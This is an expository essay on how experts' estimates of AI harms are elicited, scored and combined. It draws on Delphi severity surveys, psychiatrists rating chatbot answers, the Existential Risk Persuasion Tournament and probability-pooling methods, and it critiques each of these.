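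Mitigation lowered the estimates for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, but in relative terms it cut dangerous capabilities by 44% and competitive dynamics by 58%. The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they worried that a specific budget would anchor experts' answers, and they accept that the experts probably imagined different policies. One panelist wondered how much of the drop came from a preference for round numbers like 5 and 10.

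### How far apart the experts were

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Their estimates of it differed sharply, while average severity scores clustered around "substantial".

The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the mean, which is different from how much individuals differed. But it's possible to work backward from one to the other:

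standard deviation ≈ (width of the interval ÷ 3.92) × √(number of experts)

For dangerous capabilities, which 120 experts rated, this gives a standard deviation of (26.4 − 16.9) ÷ 3.92 × √120, or about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Nobody can answer less than zero, so a spread this wide implies many low answers and a minority of very high ones. For example, if a quarter of the experts had said 67% and the rest 6%, the mean and standard deviation would roughly match these figures, but no expert would have answered anywhere near 21.5%. The real answers were surely more varied. Still, the same calculation gives between 20 and 29 points for all five risks in the table, more than the mean in each case.

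The written comments help explain the gap. Some panelists thought the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals was implausible because current systems have no goals. Others thought a disaster was unlikely but would unfold very fast if it came. Another expected many narrow AI agents, each doing moderate damage, and so put more weight on the middle of the scale. These panelists disagree about how the harm would happen, and seeing a histogram of other people's answers is unlikely to resolve that.

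Some panelists revised their scores. One changed their scores for competitive dynamics after reading comments that traced severe disasters to companies cutting corners on safety. Another stood by their earlier estimates on overreliance. Saeri and colleagues set a numerical test for consensus about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not for severity, because a test built for single ratings doesn't suit a spread of probabilities. So "experts judged that there is a 21.5% chance" summarizes differing estimates, and the experts had not agreed on that number.

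### Why averaging the levels misleads

The researchers give each risk a single score by numbering the severity levels 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with probabilities of 20% for negligible, 30% for minor, 30% for substantial, 15% for severe and 5% for catastrophic.

Multiplying each share by the number of its level gives 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.25, which add up to a score of 2.55.

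The catastrophic level contributes 0.25 of the 2.55 score, or about a tenth. If a typical loss is $100,000 at the minor level, $10 million at substantial, $1 billion at severe and $1 trillion at catastrophic, all within the ranges on the scale, the expected loss is about $50 billion, and the catastrophic level accounts for more than 99% of it. Raising the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, and lowering the chance of severe harm by the same amount, would double the expected loss but raise the score only from 2.55 to 2.60.

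The levels are ordinal, so the numbers give their order but not the distance between them. Averaging the numbers assumes that the step from severe to catastrophic is as big as the step from negligible to minor, which nothing in the scale supports. Labeling the top level 10 instead of 5 would preserve the order, but power centralization would then have a higher average than competitive dynamics.

Two harms can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. Competitive dynamics makes up the difference at the lower severity levels. Without the catastrophic level, it averages 3.19, against 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. The intervals for the two overlap a good deal, so this gap could be due to chance. False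 information is a firmer example, because its average is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower.

### Risk matrices

Many organizations also put risks on a grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The European Commission's code of practice accepts estimates in this form. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, made the standard case against the method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

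A risk matrix can rank one risk above another that has a much larger expected loss. Suppose a matrix counts any probability of 10% or more as "likely" and any loss between $100 million and $10 billion as "severe". A 9% chance of losing $9 billion is then unlikely and severe, while an 11% chance of losing $110 million is likely and severe, so the matrix puts the $110 million risk first. But the expected loss from the $9 billion risk is $810 million, about 67 times the $12.1 million expected from the other.

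Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe harms tend to be less likely, and that in such cases they can be worse than choosing at random. AI harms usually fit this pattern, because the ones people consider most severe are mostly ones they consider unlikely.

MIT FutureTech also plots each risk's average severity against its chance of at least substantial harm, in a chart that resembles a matrix, and says that risks in the upper right need immediate attention. A risk with a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise negligible harm would sit in the lower left, because its average severity is 1.6 and its chance of substantial harm is 15%. A risk certain to injure one person badly enough to count as a casualty would be closer to the upper right, with an average severity of 3 and a likelihood of 100%. The researchers have also published the probabilities for each severity level, so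 readers can look at the chance of catastrophe directly.

### Whether the levels mean the same thing

A shared scale only works if "catastrophic" is about equally bad for every kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that this may not hold, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The scale is also inconsistent in how it matches casualties with money. The top of "substantial" is 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty, while the top of "severe" is a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. An expert who thinks in money and one who thinks in lives could therefore imagine the same event and choose different levels.

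The financial column also has a gap: "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. In the first version of the scale, "catastrophic" started at $10 billion, but six people who tested it while thinking aloud objected that some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the floor for "catastrophic" and left "severe" unchanged. One panelist asked which level to choose for a loss between the two. Saeri and colleagues reply that a sixth level would have made the task harder without adding much precision. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have been simpler.

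A bigger ambiguity is whether losses add up over the five years. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks and misinformation put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five. On that reading, some of these risks had already reached it. As one commenter wrote, "AI financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold." An expert who had a single $100 billion disaster in mind could consider the same scams and put the probability of catastrophe at a few percent. Some of the disagreement about the most severe outcomes may therefore come from different readings of the question, which a sentence of instructions could have prevented.

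The same problem affects the bottom of the scale. Almost any risk will cost someone, somewhere, more than $10,000 in five years. One panelist pointed out that a lawyer who files a brief with citations invented by AI could do that much damage in one case. Anyone who took the scale literally could put almost nothing at the lowest level, which may partly explain why the average scores bunch together.

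Panelists also didn't know whether to subtract benefits. One wrote that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose a year's work, the loss is catastrophic by the scale's definition, even if society as a whole is flourishing. Another raised a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates function for some groups of patients, so they are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. Raters could count all those deaths or only the ones that a realistic alternative would have prevented. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get.

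Saeri and colleagues reply that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale has to cover 24 risks, and they propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the severity levels. That study would help with the wording, but it would not by itself settle how many deaths are as bad as the end of democracy, which is a question about values.

### Who volunteered

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these experts rated only the risks they specialized in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, though they accept that specialists may be less well calibrated.

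One survey question offers a partial check, because all the experts, whatever their specialty, picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralization second, with 23.5%, so worry about those two isn't confined to people who study them. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity.

This doesn't show whether the whole panel is too worried. Saeri and colleagues note that their estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is a loose standard for a probability of 20%. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at about 800 million deaths produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi study's lower bar and its inclusion of financial and political harms must account for some of that difference. Reporting the mean also matters, because a few very high answers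 pull it up. In the made-up example where a quarter of experts answer 67%, the median would be 6%.

### Harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks was mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm covers this, so experts were instructed to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but they struggled. One panelist put the chance that AI systems can suffer at about one in a million, but thought that if they can, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming so far. A scale that stops at 5 cannot represent that view, and an average would round it down to "negligible". Another panelist was mainly worried about people making harmful decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings.

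Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and caution that its low ratings don't mean the experts thought it unimportant. But they still include it when they say that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that number is hard to interpret when the raters disagreed about who was being harmed.

### Psychiatrists who read the same answers

One might expect experts to agree more when they judge existing material than when they make forecasts about 2030. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists and 360 answers from AI chatbots.

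The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message. After practicing together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored the answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of any harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of what an AI can do.

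Agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores reflect almost none of the real differences between answers. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The correlation was 0.19 for the severity of harm and 0.16 for its likelihood, and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities.

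| Type of risk in the answer | Mean absolute deviation between raters, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviors | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics. By their own figures, hallucinations are very slightly more contested than either, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 of a point.

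The low correlations also make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. Their average scores for severity of harm were 4.3, 3.9 and 4.7, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. When nearly every answer looks fairly safe, the answers vary so little in severity that half-point differences in scoring are enough to hide the variation. The same three people would probably have produced higher correlations if some of the answers had been dangerous.

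The psychiatrists rated severity and likelihood of harm separately, but the two scores were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that the raters relied on an overall impression of risk. The scale also raises the correlation, because an answer with nothing harmful gets a 5 for both.

### Why expertise didn't settle it

In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good answer. Psychiatrist A asked first whether the answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never ask for help again. Psychiatrist C thought that an answer suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

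That last demand produced the widest split in the study. On boundaries and disclaimers, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist.

Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, and more practice together would not have changed what A and C wanted from a chatbot. But the wording of the scale also contributed to the disagreement. It defines a 2 as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits none of the levels, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half of the definition mattered. They could probably have agreed on whether a disclaimer was there, but they disagreed on whether there ought to be one.

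The paper also wrongly describes C as consistently the strictest rater. C's high harm scores show that C saw the least danger, since 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the paper treats them as evidence that C saw the most. C was strict about empathy and disclaimers but relatively lenient about harm.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, with no idea of the user's age, history or support at home. B said that each rater might be imagining a different person, and the same reply could help one patient and hurt another. The raters also couldn't see what happened next, such as whether a reassuring answer led someone to put off treatment for years. Without these facts, experts with the same medical knowledge can still give different scores.

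Three US-trained psychiatrists can't represent their profession, and each scored every answer only once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent their ratings would be over time. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and say that other expert panels need to repeat it before anyone generalizes from it. In the meantime, they recommend asking raters to state their approach before they start and keeping their scores separate. Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C gives a 3, which on this scale means a partial disclaimer, even though neither rater had identified one.

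## Asking experts for numbers and combining their answers

An expert who can't fit a harm into a five-level scale can estimate it directly, in deaths or dollars. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such estimates from people in comparable form. Engineers began using it on a large scale in the 1970s, for accidents too rare to estimate from past counts.

### Eliciting one quantity

Suppose a health ministry asks experts how many patients will die in 2030 because of errors in AI diagnostic software. The organizers first have to say what counts, including whether to subtract the patients the software saves. Each expert then works alone and gives three numbers: a low value that the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below, a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding, and a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below. These are the 5th, 95th and 50th percentiles,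 or quantiles. Organizers often ask for the low and high values first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The experts also write down their reasons. One may have assumed that a doctor checks every diagnosis, and another that hospitals let the software work alone. As in a Delphi study, they then see each other's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Revision helps experts who overlooked something, but they may also move toward the majority for no good reason, so organizers should keep the original answers too.

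An expert who answers 20, 200 and 2,000 is giving a 95% chance of at least 20 deaths, a 50% chance of at least 200 and a 5% chance of at least 2,000. These points form a rough exceedance curve that stops at 2,000. If the expert also believes there is a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths, that alone adds 1,000 expected deaths, five times the middle estimate. For harms with a long tail, organizers need to ask separately about much higher numbers.

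### Three ways to run a panel

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that weights experts' answers by their performance on a test. *Expert Elicitation* explains that the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, which have known answers, along with the target questions, which nobody can answer yet. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

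With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines the calibration score as a p-value. Roughly, it is the chance that an expert whose percentages were accurate would miss the expected pattern by at least this much through bad luck:

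calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges, p is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, which is commonly used to measure misfit. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half the true values outside the stated ranges, scores 0.00014.

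Experts could easily avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so analysts also compute an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes how the two scores combine into weights. The usual rule is to multiply them. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times the other expert's, the other expert would get about 1,500 times the weight.

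Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in all but one study, but the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the results. When the analysts used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the results, performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Its advantage came from giving narrower ranges, though, and equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-back questions. A panel might reasonably prefer the wider ranges for a harm whose worst cases matter most.

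Statisticians at the University of Sheffield designed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, around discussion. Experts first make their own judgments, then a facilitator helps them agree on the single probability distribution that a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to all of them. Discussion can expose misunderstandings that no formula would detect. But a persuasive speaker can sway the group, and because SHELF doesn't require test questions, there is less evidence about how accurate its results are.

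IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has experts revise their estimates privately after a discussion, then combines them with a formula. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. Analysts then stretch or shrink everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence. If an expert is 60% sure that a number lies between 100 and 700, with a best guess of 300, stretching to 90% multiplies each distance from the best guess by 1.5 and gives a range of 0 to 900. Hemming and colleagues added Cooke's weights to IDEA for a set of ecological questions. The weights improved the answers, but the researchers found no guarantee that they would help elsewhere, and left decision-makers to judge whether the extra work was worthwhile.

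Any of the three could work for AI harms that resemble past ones, but test questions are harder to find for unprecedented harms. An expert who knows last year's figures for AI accidents may have no special insight into a disaster that kills millions.

### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about these risks between June and October 2022. Participants made private forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, which is called reciprocal scoring. This method gives people a reason to think carefully if they expect the others to do the same, but it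 also rewards a good guess at the conventional view.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

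The first two rows show that the groups differed by a larger factor on extinction than on catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that experts think about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters about 11%. This comparison is only approximate, but the groups seem to have disagreed about how severe a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it was.

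Months of debate left experts and superforecasters far apart on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director gave initial medians of 6% for experts and 0.5% for superforecasters. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger was unsure whether persuasion or news during those months had moved the experts. Some exchanges made no progress because an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate and a superforecaster would reply that it was only one philosopher's opinion.

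The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants made their forecasts before most people had used a modern chatbot.

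### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' figures and the superforecasters'.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate had dropped 600,000-fold from 2% (1 in 50).

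The new survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers later removed the smallest examples, several respondents picked the smallest one left. These people may have meant only "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case their 1 in 30 million is no better an estimate than the 2%. By contrast, Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

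Experts and superforecasters may be less suggestible than the public, because they have more practice with probabilities and many had settled views beforehand. The institute had not tried the experiment on either group when Karger spoke in 2024. Even if the change of format affected their answers a thousand times less than the public's, it would still change them 600-fold, which is more than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

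Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. Some supporters of the precautionary principle conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A commenter replied that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, so the precaution might correct a rare error.

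Organizers can make estimates of small probabilities more reliable in several ways. They can ask for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and narrow it down from there. They can ask whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. They can also check a person's answers against each other. Someone who puts extinction from any biological cause at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% has implied that natural pandemics account for four-fifths of the risk, and may want to reconsider. Researchers can compare these methods by testing them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from falling refrigerators.

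### How the early questions turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

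| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One such surprise favors the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favor them by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

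Experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would miss a disaster if one occurred.

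The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. People who worry about extinction have therefore not proved to be better or worse forecasters than people who don't. But the test was unlikely to detect a difference, because accuracy varied little among participants and the two groups had often given similar short-term forecasts.

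The Olympiad result weakens one reason for a low estimate, the belief that powerful AI is far away. But when the superforecasters assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about what such systems would do and how well people would handle them, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

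Direct evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Expertise can evidently help over decades in some subjects, but nobody yet knows whether AI risk is one of them.

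### Five estimates and three averages

In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the combined estimate can depend more on the type of average than on the experts chosen.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 8.2% and the median is 1%. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.0086, which converts back to a probability of about 0.9%. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the mean implies 82 million expected deaths and the geometric mean of odds implies about 9 million.

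The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest falls to 0.000001% | Highest rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2% | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 0.14% | 1.6% |

The mean is defensible for someone who thinks that one of the five experts understands the situation correctly but has no idea which one. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the plain average, which is also the right figure for expected harm on that assumption. But the expert who said 30% supplies nearly three-quarters of the total, so one careless or exaggerated answer can dominate the mean.

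The median makes sense when some answers may be careless or the experts may have read the question differently. It also accurately reports the view of the expert in the middle. But it would stay at 1% even if the two most worried experts became certain of disaster, a change that a government would surely want to know about.

The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members have seen much the same evidence and whose errors are as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by five, the pooled odds also rise fivefold, which isn't true of the arithmetic mean. But a single tiny estimate can pull the result down a lot, as the table shows, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. This is a serious drawback because people are poor at distinguishing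 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100 million.

Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, used geometric pooling to combine its members' estimates of the chance that AI directly causes more than a million deaths in at least one of the next ten years. Six members answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and the group reported 9.7%. The median would have been 13% and the mean 17.3%. One member said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range.

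When experts estimate the size of a harm, it's better to average the probabilities they give at each level of harm than to average the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert expects 10 to 100 deaths from an accident and another expects 10,000 to 100,000. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives roughly 5,000 to 50,000, which leaves out the first expert's range entirely. Averaging their probabilities gives about a 50% chance of fewer than 100 deaths and a 50% chance of more than 10,000, which preserves the disagreement.

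### The case that these numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a probability estimate needs to be based on past cases or an accepted theory. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate asteroid impacts from physics. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgment makes speculation look like measurement. They add that nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events.

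The arithmetic supports their last point. Showing by ordinary statistical standards that a forecaster's 1% estimates are too high would take about 300 independent questions on which the event never happened. For 0.1% estimates, it would take about 3,000.

In reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting probabilities on rare and unprecedented events, as a complement to tools such as scenario planning. Stated numbers also make it possible to hold people to account later. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) answer the more general complaint that a unique event can't have a probability. Every event is unique in some respect, and they show how forecasters can become more accurate about one-off geopolitical events. This defeats the claim that uniqueness rules out useful forecasts. But those forecasters learn from frequent feedback, which people who forecast extinction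 lack, so the problem of checking extinction forecasts remains.

Karger argues that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down, and suggests testing a decision against both a 0.3% risk and a 3% risk. If the decision is the same either way, it doesn't matter which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favor policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, but they reject treating any one of those estimates as authoritative. Their objection seems right for extinction, where the format of a question can change answers by a factor of 600,000. It is much weaker for forecasts of next year's AI accidents, which people can check against what happens.

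### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using more than one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is how much the evidence against the outcome leaves open, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

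An expert could divide a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Lohn converts these into a probability with the formula C ÷ (C + N) and applies it to the tournament's follow-up project, where skeptics initially estimated 0.1% and the concerned group 25%. The skeptics might have meant C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe, and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

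That result depends heavily on the formula, which leaves out ignorance. It would be just as reasonable to divide the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The same numbers would then give probabilities of about 25% and 50%, a twofold disagreement instead of a 250-fold one.

Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives a belief and plausibility of 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule is an important shortcoming and that the new numbers may be no more accurate than probabilities. It is still worth asking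 experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, because someone who says 25% after ruling out most routes to disaster should get a different follow-up question from someone who says 25% because they have no idea.

### Asking what worries people instead

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. The team avoided forecasts, arguing that questions about probabilities and technological milestones hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science.

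Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorts 3,718 of the answers by topic. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). This ranking depends on how finely the team divided the topics. Existential risk had 3.4%, but alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together these five make up as much as 12%, more than any single category. Merging the various kinds of misuse would give a still larger group, nearly 25%.

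The 3% is also consistent with the surveys that collect probabilities. A researcher can give human extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. A person's top worry reflects likelihood, severity, timing and what they feel able to change, and we can't tell from the answer how much each factor mattered. Open questions are better for finding harms that survey designers would not have listed. The UCL answers included worries about lost skills, low-quality content flooding the internet, and AI progress stalling.

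## Finding which belief accounts for the disagreement

Changing one belief at a time and measuring how far an estimate moves shows how much each belief contributes to it. Several methods do this for two people who disagree.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization in California, popularized a way of arguing called double crux. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main point in dispute. In a double crux, two people look for one question that is a crux for both of them.

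Suppose Ana thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and Ben doesn't. Ana would stop worrying if she learned that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and Ben would start worrying if he learned that they couldn't. They should first argue about whether people could always switch off such a system, which is a narrower question and easier to investigate.

Double crux looks for a question whose answer would change both people's minds. Often there isn't one, because people hold a view for several reasons and would keep it even if they gave up any one of them. The method also leaves out how likely each answer is. Ben might say he'd change his mind if an AI system killed 100,000 people, but if he is almost sure that won't happen, he doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it does.

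### Splitting an estimate into steps

When several beliefs matter, two people can each break their estimate into a chain of conditional steps. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × …

Here is a made-up chain for Ana and Ben.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Ratio | Share of the gap |
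|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at most mental work by 2100 | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2% |
| Given that, some systems pursue goals that threaten humanity | 50% | 5% | 10 | 42% |
| Given both, people fail to stop them | 60% | 20% | 3 | 20% |
| Given all three, humanity never recovers | 70% | 10% | 7 | 36% |
| Whole chain | 18.9% | 0.08% | 236 | 100% |

The last column uses a logarithmic scale. Ana and Ben's different views on how soon powerful AI will arrive account for 2% of their disagreement.

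The main objection to long chains is that they can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, and ten steps multiply to 3%. Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the total, because each half is more probable than the original step, but people may not raise their probabilities enough. For example, the third step in the table assumes a world where AI systems already threaten humanity. That world is hard to imagine, and someone who judges the step from today's world may give too low a probability. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the total leaves out any route that skips a step.

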